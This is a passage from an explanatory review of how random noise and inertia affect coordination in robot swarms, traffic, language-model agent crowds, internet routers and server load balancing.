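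For a team of a given size, the number of goals reached peaked just above the critical noise level, since more noise only lengthened the trips. Adding robots increases the total until the extra noise needed to keep them moving loses more goals than the added robots gain. The formulas give an optimum of about 50 robots with a σ of about 1.25, and the simulations gave a similar result. At that optimum, each trip is more than twice as long as a straight line, and a robot is blocked about a quarter of the time. The team reaches about 17 times as many goals as one robot driving straight in an empty arena.

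Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with small wheeled robots in an arena 1.2 metres across, using an overhead camera to detect when a robot's cone was occupied. They ran six five-minute trials for each combination of team size and noise. The number of goals again rose and then fell as noise increased, and denser teams did best with more noise. The best noise level matched that in simulations of the same arena for every team size except five robots, where it was 0.5 in the experiment and 0.75 in the simulation. The researchers tested no level in between. Because they set the noise level σ themselves, these trials are stronger evidence than the ant experiment that noise causes the improvement.

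Liu and colleagues also programmed simulated robots to head straight for their goals and turn in a random direction only when blocked. These robots reached about twice as many goals as those with constant noise. A central planner instead planned the robots' routes one after another, avoiding conflicts with routes already planned. At high densities, the robots with occasional noise reached only about 30% of the planner's maximum. In uncrowded arenas the two performed almost equally well, and the planner needed so much more computing that the robots with occasional noise reached up to 80 times as many goals per second of computer time.

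Noise therefore helps these robots most when something is wrong. People in the laboratory route game of Helbing and colleagues learned a similar habit and switched routes least when the roads were balanced. But the robots, like the ants, were escaping deadlocks. The robots had no shared record to overreact to, so their trials do not test whether noise prevents overshooting.

### Two lines of cars

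In a single lane of traffic, with no fork or fixed deadlock, each driver mostly reacts to the car ahead. A small disturbance either fades as it passes down the line or grows into a stop-and-go wave. Two recent studies appear to disagree about whether variation helps.

| | Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* | Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* |
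|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 25 cars with human drivers, compared with simulated cars on identical cruise control | 22 identical simulated cars on a ring |
| Variation | Drivers change their spacing with speed | Random errors in measuring the gap ahead |
| Result | Disturbances faded behind human drivers and grew in the simulated line | Errors started a stop-and-go wave that would not otherwise have formed |

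Zhou and colleagues ran their platoon, or line of cars, in the Chinese city of Hefei. In the run they show, the leader averaged about 39 km/h and no wave formed. They had no comparable platoon of real cars on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, so they simulated one with settings estimated from commercial systems. Six bands of slow traffic developed in the simulation. In matched simulations, this kind of amplification was associated with 2.7 to 5 times as much fuel use and carbon emissions.

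In their account, the human advantage comes from the room drivers leave, not from randomness. Cruise control keeps a nearly constant time gap, so the distance to the car ahead grows in proportion to speed. Above a certain speed, human drivers leave more room than this. When the car ahead slows a little, the extra room absorbs some of the change, and the driver behind has less to react to. This works more like inertia than noise, although Zhou and colleagues call it only a plausible mechanism.

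In the simplest car-following models, each car adjusts its speed only to the gap ahead, and small disturbances die out along the line if the adjustment takes less than half the desired time gap. A car that keeps a one-second gap must adjust within half a second, while one that keeps a two-second gap has a full second. Korbmacher and colleagues note that commercial cruise control seems to respond too slowly to meet such conditions. Waves can therefore form among cars using it even without noise.

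Korbmacher and colleagues used a model in which small disturbances always die out, whatever the settings. They simulated 22 cars on a 231-metre ring, copying a well-known experiment in which real drivers started with equal spacing and eventually produced a wave. Every hundredth of a second, each simulated driver misjudged the gap by a new random amount, with a standard deviation of 2.8 metres. A single wave appeared after about two minutes, as on the real ring.

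The errors did not cancel out, because the model's drivers react more strongly when the gap looks short. The cars start 7.5 metres apart at 30 km/h. A driver who underestimates the gap by 2.8 metres brakes at about 1 metre per second squared, but one who overestimates it by the same amount accelerates at only 0.45. Errors that average zero therefore cause too much braking overall. Large enough errors push the line past a threshold beyond which the wave sustains itself, helped by the model's slow response when a stopped car restarts. When Korbmacher and colleagues strengthened the drivers' response and added a small constant push towards acceleration, smooth traffic became much more stable. They note that random errors would not have changed the stability of a model with a linear response.

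The two studies are compatible, because one concerns a systematic habit of keeping more distance and the other concerns random misjudgement, and the same drivers could show both.

Car-following differs from route choice in how individual errors combine. When drivers choose between two roads, the outcome depends on the total on each, and independent errors largely cancel in a total. In a line of cars, each driver reacts to the errors of the driver ahead, so even independent errors can do damage. The platoon results show that identical controllers can amplify a disturbance, which is a reason to test whether identical navigation programs synchronise. They don't show that varied or random drivers would spread better across roads. A fleet that chose routes by coin toss could fill both roads evenly and still produce stop-and-go waves on each.

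## Experiments with language-model agents

Simulated cars on identical cruise control amplified one another's disturbances. Language-model agents can be just as uniform, because thousands of them may run the same model. Researchers can change one sentence of these agents' input, or how randomly they choose, while keeping everything else the same, which is hard to do with commuters or ants.

### Why copies of one model choose alike

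A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens, picking each one at random according to the probabilities it gives to every possible next token. Copies of a model with the same prompt have the same probabilities, but each copy picks independently. If the probabilities are 90% for road A and 10% for road B, two copies choose the same road 82% of the time, and about 45 out of 50 copies choose road A.

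Suppose a traffic message favours one road each day, and each copy takes that road with probability q. If the message favours both roads equally often, the correlation between any two copies is (2q − 1)², by a formula in *Crowded at the Frontier*. At q = 0.8 the correlation is 0.36, which gives 50 copies a volatility of about 19 and adds 15 minutes to the average trip on the two identical roads. If the message favours the same road every day, the correlation is zero, because the copies leave that road independently of one another. The delay is still 15 minutes, because the average load is uneven.

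### Ways to make a model's choice random

Sampling temperature uses the same formula as the thermal minority game, applied to tokens instead of forecasting rules. Suppose a model favours one road by 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.7 the odds rise to about 700 to 1, and at 2 they fall to about 10 to 1. Temperature therefore has little effect when the model is nearly certain, and a setting high enough to vary its choice of road can degrade the rest of the text. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) dropped three of their 16 models from a temperature test because extreme settings made the output unintelligible.

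A random override is a simple program outside the model that flips the agent's final choice with a fixed probability ε, whatever the model's reasoning. This multiplies the gap between the agent's preference and 50% by 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.15, a 90% preference for one road becomes 78%, and the correlation between agents' choices falls by about half if both roads are equally popular on average.

Each agent's prompt can include its own private random number. An agent that takes road A whenever its number is below 0.5 chooses that road with probability 0.5, and one that goes to the bar whenever its number is below 0.6 plays Zambrano's equilibrium. If the model doesn't use the number, the extra line changes only the wording of the prompt.

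### Fifty agents and four traffic messages

In the main experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, 50 agents chose between two identical roads on 60 simulated mornings. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, at a sampling temperature of 0.7. The prompt contained the rules, the agent's road and travel time on each of the last five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react.

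Each of the four conditions had ten crowds. In the first, crowds got no traffic message. In the second, they got the previous day's travel times on both roads, and in the third, a tip naming the road that had been less crowded. In the fourth, they got the same tip plus a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, so that road might become congested.

| Daily message | Agents taking yesterday's emptier road | Agents changing roads each day | Mean travel time |
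|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 66% | 71 min |
| Tip | 54% | about 70% | 64 min |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 7% | 95 min |

Every crowd did worse than it would have by tossing coins independently, which takes 60.8 minutes, compared with 60 for an even split. Agents that received no message knew only their own recent trips but still moved together. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which turned a split of 29 to 21 into one of 2 to 48.

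Seeing the travel times of both roads helped these agents, but it hurt a crowd of simple learners that Ezaki and colleagues simulated for comparison. The learners kept a running estimate of each road's travel time and chose partly at random, with a temperature of about 10 minutes. When they learned only from their own trips, the share of drivers on a road differed from one half by 0.06 on average, about the same as if they had chosen by coin toss. When they saw both roads' times, the difference rose to 0.44 and the crowd swung from one road to the other.

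This fits the earlier calculation for forgetful drivers. The learners discount about half of their record each day and have a reaction strength a of at least 8, above the 6 at which overshooting starts. They synchronised much less when each learned only from its own experience, which bears on a question the proofs left open.

With the tip alone, agents split almost evenly on average. The remaining delay came from day-to-day fluctuations in how many followed the tip, which were about five times as large as independent choices would produce.

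Adding the warning led about 48 of the 50 agents to take the same road every day. The agents avoided the advertised road, so it stayed empty, and the next day's message advertised it again. In one run, 89% of the reasons the agents gave mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice. An agent that switched alone would have saved about 69 minutes. The few that switched usually went back the next day. All ten crowds persisted when the researchers continued the runs to day 100.

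The agents were sticking to a rule, "avoid the advertised road", rather than to a particular road, although their behaviour looks like extreme inertia. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times on day 31, between 86% and 98% of agents changed roads that morning. This moved the jam to the other road, and the average trip fell to between 67 and 74 minutes only over the following days.

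### Temperature, reasoning and other models

Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had almost no effect. All five crowds that received the warning still froze on one road, and the warning still added about 28 minutes to the average trip. The warned agents were already choosing almost independently. Their shared bias against the advertised road caused the jam, and a modest rise in temperature was not enough to remove it.

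Ezaki and colleagues did not test randomly overriding the agents' choices. If the agents otherwise behaved the same, flipping 15% of final choices would raise the share on the empty road from 4% to about 18% and shorten the average trip from 95 to about 77 minutes. Replacing half of all choices with coin tosses would shorten it to about 69 minutes.

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering, had a larger effect than temperature. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini's average trip fell from 91.5 minutes without reasoning to 70.0 with low effort and 74.7 with medium effort. Reasoning had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. Without it, Luna's crowds shifted away from the advertised road but didn't freeze. With medium effort, its default, all ten crowds froze, and the average trip took 92.4 minutes in the five that got only the tip and 89.5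 in the five that also got the warning.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, small models from Anthropic and Google, tended to avoid the advertised road even without the warning. The warning strengthened this tendency but lengthened the average trip by only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none of their crowds froze.

### Warning only some of the drivers

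Giving agents different messages helped more than raising the temperature. Ezaki and colleagues gave the tip and warning to some agents in a crowd of 20 and plain travel times to the rest. The average trip took 71 minutes with no warned agents, 65 with five, 69 with ten, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. In crowds of 50, warning 12 agents gave the best result.

Agents who saw travel times took the emptier road about 70% of the time, which was too often, and warned agents took it only about 4% of the time. If 30% of the crowd gets the warning, the share on the emptier road is

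0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%.

Like the contrary responders in Bonn, the warned agents offset the others without any added randomness. But the loads still fluctuated more than independent choices would produce, and even the best mixture did worse than 20 agents choosing by coin toss, who would average 62 minutes.

### People on the same roads

The people in this study did not need such an arrangement. In 12 groups of 20 playing for 40 rounds, they averaged 62.0 minutes with travel times and 61.8 minutes with the tip and warning. GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

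Some people nearly always took the advertised road and others nearly always avoided it. Under the warning, a person's habit in the first half of the game correlated at 0.81 with their habit in the second. These habits balanced out, so the average person took the advertised road 51% of the time. Of 100 GPT agents under the same warning, 98 took it on fewer than one day in ten. Ezaki and colleagues note that their design cannot show whether the differences among people kept the roads balanced.

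They then mixed people and agents in 24 groups of 20, all with the tip and warning. The participants knew that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many.

| Agents in the group | How often people took the advertised road | Mean trip, people | Mean trip, agents | Mean trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
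| 15 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |

The people filled much of the road that the agents left empty. With 15 agents, the people could hardly have cut the group's average travel time further, because 15 cars on one road and five on the other give an average of 70 minutes. But the agents bore nearly all the remaining delay. No agent averaged less than 60 minutes, while 129 of the 240 people did. If agents drove on behalf of clients, people who delegated the choice would arrive later than those who chose for themselves.

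Alert drivers can profit when most drivers are slow to switch, as they did here. This also helped the agents, who had averaged about 96 minutes in agent-only groups. The people adapted without knowing whom they were playing. On average, they guessed that 63% of their group was automated, when the true figure was 25%.

Groups that needed more people filled first, so the number of agents in a group depended partly on when its people were recruited. The researchers also authorised some of the sessions after seeing early results. Even so, the imbalance between the roads grew with the number of agents in all eight sets of three groups.

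### Overload in groups of three or four

Mori and Johnson gave three or four agents control of units that each need one share of a limited resource, such as power or bandwidth. Requesting a share corresponds to going to the bar, and the system overloads if more agents request a share than it can serve. With four agents and two shares, agents that each request a share with probability one half overload the system in 31.25% of rounds on average. Small language models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and large ones in 72.5%.

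Correlated reasoning, the paper's explanation, can't fully account for this. Every overloaded round involves at least three requests, so if demand averaged two, at most two-thirds of rounds could be overloaded, however strongly the agents' choices were correlated. The large models overloaded 72.5% of rounds, so their demand must have averaged more than two requests.

Runs with a shared personality prompt support the same conclusion. Three agents told that they were optimists overloaded a single share in 89% of rounds, but their choices were nearly uncorrelated from round to round. Three independent agents who each requested a share 80% of the time would overload it about as often. Cautious agents overloaded the system in 25.0% of rounds, close to the 25.9% expected if each independently requested a share with probability one third.

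Decisions varied more when Mori and Johnson flipped 15% of final choices than when they relied on a sampling temperature of 0.7. More variety does not necessarily mean fewer overloads, however, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of flipping, because the runs with flipping also used the models' default temperature, usually 1.0.

They acknowledge other confounds. The 43 runs differed at once in number of agents, capacity, model size, personality prompts and randomisation method. They also give no confidence intervals for the comparison between large and small models. The figures are better evidence that these agents requested too much than that stronger models coordinate worse.

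### How much randomness a growing bloc needs

*Crowded at the Frontier* studies what happens as a stronger model spreads among agents playing the minority game. Suppose the agents on a weaker model slightly favour one side, each choosing it with probability 1/2 + c. Agents on the stronger model notice this and choose the other side with probability q.

Count a choice of the favoured side as +1 and a choice of the other as −1. An agent on the weaker model then contributes 2c on average, and one on the stronger model contributes −(2q − 1). If a share f of the crowd uses the stronger model, the average contribution is

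2c(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

When this is positive, most agents choose the favoured side, and agents on the stronger model mostly win by avoiding it. When it is negative, most agents choose the other side, and agents on the stronger model mostly lose. With c = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the sign changes at f = 0.25.

Now let each agent on the stronger model replace its choice with a fair coin toss with probability r. Its average contribution shrinks to −(1 − r)(2q − 1), and the sum stays positive if r is above

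r*(f) = 1 − 2c(1 − f) / ((2q − 1)f).

If half the crowd uses the stronger model, r* = 1 − (0.2 × 0.5)/(0.6 × 0.5), so these agents must toss a coin for at least 67% of their choices. If 90% use it, the minimum rises to r* = 1 − (0.2 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.9), or 96%.

A winner gains one point and a loser loses one. At f = 0.5, agents on the stronger model lose 0.6 points per round on average if they never toss coins, and gain nearly 0.2 if they toss coins just over 67% of the time. At f = 0.9, the most they can gain is about 0.02. The crowd's volatility also falls, from about 4.8 to just under 1 with 101 agents and f = 0.5.

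A fixed rate of coin tossing is not enough. Tossing a coin for 67% of choices is about right at f = 0.5, but at f = 0.9 the stronger model's users are still in the majority and lose 0.2 points per round. The right rate is also hard to sustain, because an agent that stops tossing coins while the others toss them often enough gains 0.6 points per round instead of 0.2. If many agents stop, they end up in the majority again.

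### A pilot with private random numbers

A pilot experiment in the same paper had 11 agents play a minority game with a memory of three rounds. Some agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis used the last 50. In half of the conditions, every agent's prompt contained a private random number between 0 and 1, which the agent was told it could use or ignore.

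In the table, the advantage is the difference in average score per round between Pro and Flash-Lite agents. The last column gives the value of r* from the formula, using the pilot's estimates of c (0.039) and q (0.737). The formula describes a very large crowd, so it is only a rough guide for 11 agents.

| Pro agents out of 11 | Correlation between Pro agents, without and with the number | Advantage, without and with the number | Coin-toss rate needed |
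|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | +0.11, −0.04 | none |
| 2 | 0.24, 0.01 | −0.02, −0.04 | 26% |
| 3 | 0.22, 0.21 | −0.04, +0.03 | 56% |
| 6 | 0.25, 0.09 | −0.33, −0.24 | 86% |

The number lowered the correlation with two or six Pro agents, but not with three. It did not restore their advantage in any of these cases, and a single Pro agent lost its small lead. With six Pro agents, volatility fell from 1.60 to 1.06.

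The agents' choices suggest why the number had so little effect. An agent using it in the obvious way would choose side A whenever it was below one half. Pro's choices matched this rule in 58% of cases, against 50% by chance, which means that about a sixth of them followed the number. Under the formula, six Pro agents would need to toss coins for more than five-sixths of their choices. Flash-Lite agents mentioned the number in 88% of their explanations, but their choices matched the rule only 52% of the time.

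The coin tosses explain only part of the fall in correlations. The extra line in the prompt may have changed how Pro reasoned, and Flash-Lite's behaviour changed too. Volatility in a crowd made up only of Flash-Lite agents fell from 1.00 to 0.67, which independent coin tosses could not achieve. Every agent received the number, so the pilot can't separate its effect on Pro from its effect on the other agents.

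### When agents must differ and when they must agree

Ballestero and colleagues tested the effect of temperature more directly, in a two-player game. Each player answers an open question, such as naming a city or a colour. In one version both players win if their answers match, and in another they win if their answers differ. The researchers put 12 questions to 16 language models, 50 times each, and to about 300 people.

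When the goal was to match, two copies of the same model succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When the goal was to differ, the copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Pairs of different models matched in 8% of cases. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy of itself lowered the failure rate by only about two percentage points.

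Ballestero and colleagues repeated the game with ten of the models at the highest and lowest temperatures each allowed. Higher temperature made copies agree less often whatever the goal, which helped when they had to differ but hurt when they had to match. Even at the highest settings, people were better at differing. Asking a model to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random worked better than the ordinary instruction to differ, and two copies then agreed only 12% of the time. The models could therefore be much less predictable than they were when they tried to outguess a partner.

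Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, found the same trade-off when two agents had to collect eight balls within ten steps. In one version, an agent could take a ball only if the other chose a different one. At temperature zero, identical agents chose the same ball at every step and never finished. A higher temperature sometimes led them to choose different balls, but it lowered their success in another version, where both had to choose the same ball.

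If two copies choose randomly and independently among K options, with the same probabilities, they pick different ones with probability at most 1 − 1/K, which is 7/8 for eight balls but only 1/2 for two roads.

Public labels can do better than randomness because they let copies follow one plan in different roles. Calling one agent Leader and the other Follower did not help by itself. But when Yuan and colleagues prompted each agent to divide the task based on the scene and then take the part its label implied, success across their tests rose to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. On the two roads, the equivalent would be sending odd-numbered drivers one way and even-numbered drivers the other.

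### Overcorrecting and staying put

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied overshooting in a game where each player submits a number and the group tries to make the sum equal a hidden target. After each round, the players learn how far the sum was from the target or, in some games, only whether it was too high or too low. If three players each submit 10 and the target is 60, the sum is 30 too low. If each of them then adds 30, the next sum is 120.

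On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error, and groups of language models about 139%. People also changed their numbers less as they approached the target. In games that reported the exact error, no language-model agent kept the same number throughout, but 19% of people in groups of 10 to 17 did, which left fewer players to coordinate.

In groups of two or three agents, results were broadly similar for temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and giving the agents different temperatures had minimal effect. Mixing different models made the agents' behaviour more varied but did not improve performance.

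Inertia had a clearer effect. Maini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, by rewarding it for repeating its previous number and giving a sensible reason. During training, the chance that an agent repeated its number rose from near zero to almost 100%. Groups often solved the most games, and in the fewest rounds, at intermediate points in training. Too little inertia made groups overshoot the target and too much kept them from reaching it, as with drivers who switch routes too readily or hardly ever. The researchers tested one model in 15 games per setting, so the best level of inertia is uncertain.

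### Messages, visibility and dice outside the model

In most of these experiments, agents could neither communicate nor see what any particular agent did. Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, let 20 GPT-4o agents move around a grid with a bar in the middle and send messages to others nearby. The prompt gave them no goal. Agents inside the bar learned whether it was crowded, defined as having at least 12 of the 20 agents there.

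In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance rose to the threshold and then tended to settle slightly above it. Agents inside the bar stayed where they were in 76.5% of steps when it was uncrowded and 42.4% when it was crowded. Those who remained after it first became crowded had been there longer than those who left.

The crowd did not swing between empty and full, but this is little evidence of how random choice affects crowding, since all runs used a temperature of 0.7. Agents also moved one square at a time from random starting points, so they could not all arrive or leave at once. That alone would make the crowd's size change gradually, whether or not the messages helped.

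In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) let ten identical agents observe one another's past choices through networks of 0 to 90 links. More links tended to help or make no difference in games where imitation benefits the group. In their version of El Farol, the group's total score tended to fall as links were added, although not at every step. They argue that agents who see more of each other's choices depend on them more and move together. Hiding information can therefore weaken synchronisation without adding randomness, though they tested only one small language model.

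Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, moved the randomness out of the language model. The language model reviews each day's travel times for a group of similar travellers and selects routes for the group to use more. A fixed formula then raises the probabilities of those routes by an amount that shrinks over time, and each traveller draws a route independently from these probabilities. On three road networks, traffic settled close to equilibrium. Traffic stayed unstable when the language model made the whole decision.

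This design replaces many models with one and also weakens the reaction over time, so it is good evidence for the combination but does not show how much the independent draws contribute.

### Small samples and changing models

A crowd counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because the agents affect one another. The main experiment by Ezaki and colleagues involved 118,000 decisions but only 40 crowds. That was enough to establish the effect of the warning on GPT-5.4 mini, because the warning lengthened the average trip by 27 to 32 minutes in all ten matched pairs of crowds. The pilot with private random numbers made 31,900 calls in 29 runs, with one to three runs per condition. A single Pro agent led by 0.11 points per round, with a standard error of 0.13, so the lead could easily be chance.

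None of these experiments raised the rate of random overrides step by step in a large crowd while holding everything else fixed. The temperature comparisons are better controlled, but the one by Ezaki and colleagues covers only 0.7 to 1.0, and those covering wider ranges involve pairs or very small groups.

The models also change quickly. Two of the 16 that Ballestero and colleagues tested in November 2025 were no longer available for their follow-up experiments, and Mori and Johnson's group of small models included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now several generations old. But when Ezaki and colleagues repeated three of the runs that included the warning, about four weeks after the main experiment, the results hardly changed.

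A remedy that works for one model can fail for a newer one. Warning about 30% of drivers balances the roads only because of how GPT-5.4 mini responds to the two messages. GPT-6 Luna at its default setting took the emptier road only 5% of the time with the tip alone, so its responses would have to be measured before reusing the old mixture. Randomly flipping 15% of final choices has a more predictable effect, since it shrinks any model's bias by 30%, but whether that is enough depends on how large the bias was.

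## Computer networks and navigation services in operation

Engineers were dealing with synchronised programs long before language models existed, and some of their remedies have been in use for decades. In one large network, they changed the routing rule and measured the result. Randomised advice for drivers, however, exists mainly in theory and simulation.

### Routers that fall into step

Routers pass packets of data across a network, and many of them tell their neighbours at regular intervals which destinations they can reach. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) describes a laboratory network in Berkeley where each router sent such a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart in 1988, all the routers were sending at the same time, although each ran its own timer.

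Floyd and Jacobson explain this with a model in which a router resets its timer only after finishing all its current work. Suppose preparing or reading a message takes 0.11 seconds, and router A's timer goes off 0.05 seconds before router B's. B's message reaches A while A is still preparing its own, so A has to read it too and finishes 0.22 seconds after its timer went off. B has to read A's message and prepare its own, so it finishes at the same moment. Both then reset their timers together and stay synchronized.

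A synchronised group also takes longer over each round than a lone router, because every member processes all the others' messages before it resets its timer. With the timings above and timers that vary randomly by up to 0.1 seconds, a group of ten falls about 0.9 seconds further behind a lone router each round. Its messages therefore come to coincide with those of other routers, which then join the group.

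Random variation in the timers can also pull a group apart. The router whose timer goes off first escapes if it finishes its message and resets its timer before any other member sends one. If each timer varies by up to Tr seconds either way and a message takes Tc seconds to process, a group of i routers loses a member in any one round with a probability of roughly

(1 − Tc/(2Tr))^i.

The table applies this formula to a group of 20.

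| Random variation Tr | Chance that the group loses a router in one round |
|---|---|
| half the processing time | 0 |
| equal to the processing time | one in a million |
| 2.8 times the processing time | 2% |
| 10 times the processing time | 36% |

If the random variation in the timers (Tr) is at most half the time a router takes to process a routing message (Tc), all the timers go off within one processing time of each other, so no router can leave the synchronised group. Very small random variations even help to start the synchronisation, because routers with almost perfectly regular timers take longer to synchronise.

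The simulations showed the same pattern. When Tr was 0.6 times the processing time, 20 routers that started out of step were all in step after 17 hours. When Tr equalled the processing time, this took 11 days. When Tr was 2.8 times the processing time, routers that started in step had fallen out of step after 10 hours.

The number of routers matters as much as the size of the random variation, Tr. A larger synchronised group is harder for a router to leave and drifts faster into the remaining routers, so the network switches abruptly between unsynchronised and synchronised states. For Tr = 0.3 seconds, Floyd and Jacobson calculated that a network is almost always unsynchronised below about 22 routers and almost always synchronised above it. Adding a single router can therefore synchronise the whole network, much as extra drivers can make a crowd choosing between two roads start to overshoot.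 This threshold is uncertain because the calculation overestimated the simulated times by a factor of two or three.

Floyd and Jacobson recommend varying the interval between a router's routing messages, either by adding a random variation of at least ten times the message processing time or by drawing each interval at random from between half and one and a half times the average. Timing the messages with a clock that ignores the router's workload would also prevent routers from gradually synchronizing. But routers that restarted together after a power cut would then stay synchronized indefinitely, since nothing would separate them.

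This is noise in timing. It determines when a router sends its message and does not choose the path that packets take.

Floyd and Jacobson saw the synchronisation on a real network but tested the remedy only by calculation and simulation. They also could not show that synchronisation was harming the internet. In 1992, at least 3% of their test packets from Berkeley to Harvard and MIT went missing, and on the MIT route the losses recurred every 90 seconds. Certain routers were dropping packets because they stopped forwarding while they processed large updates. There was no direct evidence that these updates were synchronised, and a software change that let the routers forward packets during updates solved the problem.

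### Jitter in the internet's routing standard

The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's separate networks use to exchange routes, has for decades included random variation in its timers, known as jitter. The current standard, *BGP-4* (Rekhter, 2006), recommends multiplying four timers by a random factor between 0.75 and 1, with a new factor each time. One of these timers sets the minimum wait before a router announces a new route to the same destination. Jitter changes its default of 30 seconds to between 22.5 and 30 seconds.

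The previous version of the standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Jitter*, used the same range for three timers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, has been working on a replacement. Its July draft, *BGP-4* (2026), keeps the current wording.

The standard uses jitter to prevent peaks in a single router's messages and does not mention synchronization between routers, which was Floyd and Jacobson's concern. BGP routers also send changes as they happen instead of repeating their full tables on a schedule, so the mechanism in Berkeley applies to them less directly. By Floyd and Jacobson's ten-times rule, the jitter on a 30-second timer would be enough to prevent synchronization among routers that process a message in less than about 0.4 seconds.

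Routers may not follow a standard's recommendations. In *BGP timer jitter?*, a mailing-list user with the pseudonym bored to death (2010) reported that a Cisco router was sending its keepalive messages, which confirm that a connection is still up, every 60 seconds to within a thousandth of a second. This was one router in 2010, so it is weak evidence about current equipment.

### Swinging links on the ARPANET

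Routing on the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, overreacted to changes in delay. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain that from 1979 each node measured the average delay on its outgoing links over ten seconds and reported large changes to all the other nodes. Every node then sent its packets for each destination along one path at a time, the one with the lowest total delay.

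This worked well in light traffic, when delays hardly depended on the nodes' choices. But suppose two equal links, A and B, connect the two halves of a busy network, and most traffic is on A. The nodes receive reports that A is slow and B is fast, and all of them switch to B at once. The next reports show the opposite, and the traffic moves back. This is the same cycle as that of the crowd on two roads, but it takes minutes instead of two days. One link is overloaded while the other is nearly idle, so about half of the capacity is wasted.

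The reported delays also exaggerated the difference between links. A busy link could have a reported delay 20 times that of an idle link of the same speed, although four times the normal level was enough to drive more than 90% of the traffic off an average link.

In July 1987, engineers replaced the reported delay with a cost that varied less and changed more slowly. On a standard link, the cost stayed at its minimum until the link was half full, and never exceeded three times the minimum. Each new measurement was averaged equally with the previous average. Between two reports, the cost could change by at most slightly more than half its minimum value, so a link needed about four reports to go from the lowest cost to the highest. A link that came back into service started at its highest cost and attracted traffic gradually. If normal traffic filled 75% of an average link's capacity, the old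 rule would have driven away more than 90% of that traffic and the new one less than 30%.

| Peak-hour measurement | May 1987 | August 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 366 kbit/s | 414 kbit/s |
| Round-trip delay | 635 ms | 339 ms |
| Average path actually taken | 4.91 links | 3.70 links |
| Shortest possible path, on average | 3.97 links | 3.24 links |

Delay fell by nearly half while traffic rose by 13%. This compares one network before and after a change, with no control. Khanna and Zinky acknowledge that packets also had shorter distances to cover in August, which explains part of the improvement, but they attribute most of it to the new cost rule. The number of packets lost to congestion also dropped sharply as soon as the rule took effect.

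Damping, like inertia among drivers, weakened the reaction that all the nodes shared, which is part of what noise does elsewhere. But the repair involved no randomness, and the nodes still responded to the same reports at the same time. The traffic spread out because packets had different alternatives. When a link's routing cost doubles, packets with an equally good path elsewhere leave it first, and those facing a long detour stay.

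Damping would only make the swings slower or smaller, and would not divide traffic between two links that are exactly equal for every packet. Khanna and Zinky note that their rule works best when traffic consists of many small flows, and that a few large flows would require a method that splits traffic across several paths.

They also considered having nodes recalculate their routes at different times, which would have addressed the synchronisation directly. This would have required extensive changes to the ARPANET. Packets carried only their destination, and each node along the way chose the next link, so neighbouring nodes working from different costs could have passed a packet back and forth in a loop.

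### Herding on old information

Systems that divide work among servers face a version of the El Farol problem, because a server slows down when too many tasks pick it. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* models tasks that choose servers using queue lengths that may be out of date. If tasks pick servers at random and the servers are busy 90% of the time, the average task takes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the average service time to finish, including the wait.

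Suppose 100 such servers update the record once every ten service times, and the latest update shows ten empty servers. About 900 tasks arrive before the next update, and each server can finish about ten in that time. The number of tasks each empty server receives depends on the rule for choosing a server.

| How each task chooses | Tasks sent to each empty server |
|---|---|
| Shortest reported queue of all | 90 |
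| Shortest reported queue of three random servers | 25 |
| Shorter reported queue of two random servers | 17 |
| One server at random | 9 |

In Mitzenmacher's simulations with 100 servers, joining the shortest queue worked best when the information about queue lengths was current. When updates were even slightly delayed, it did worse than choosing a server at random, especially under heavy load. Over a wide range of delays, the best of these methods was to pick two servers at random and join the one with the shorter reported queue, which also beat comparing three. Choosing a single server at random was best only when updates were very rare. Simulations with eight servers gave similar results.

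Each task always takes the better of the servers it sees, but chance determines which servers it sees. Two tasks that arrive together therefore seldom compare the same servers. This noise differs from random action and random rule choice.

Mitzenmacher also varied the age of the information. When every task used queue lengths from a fixed time earlier, the shortest-queue method again did badly. When the age varied randomly from task to task around the same average, all the methods did much better. Tasks arriving together then used information of different ages, but some of it was nearly current, so variety was not the only reason for the improvement.

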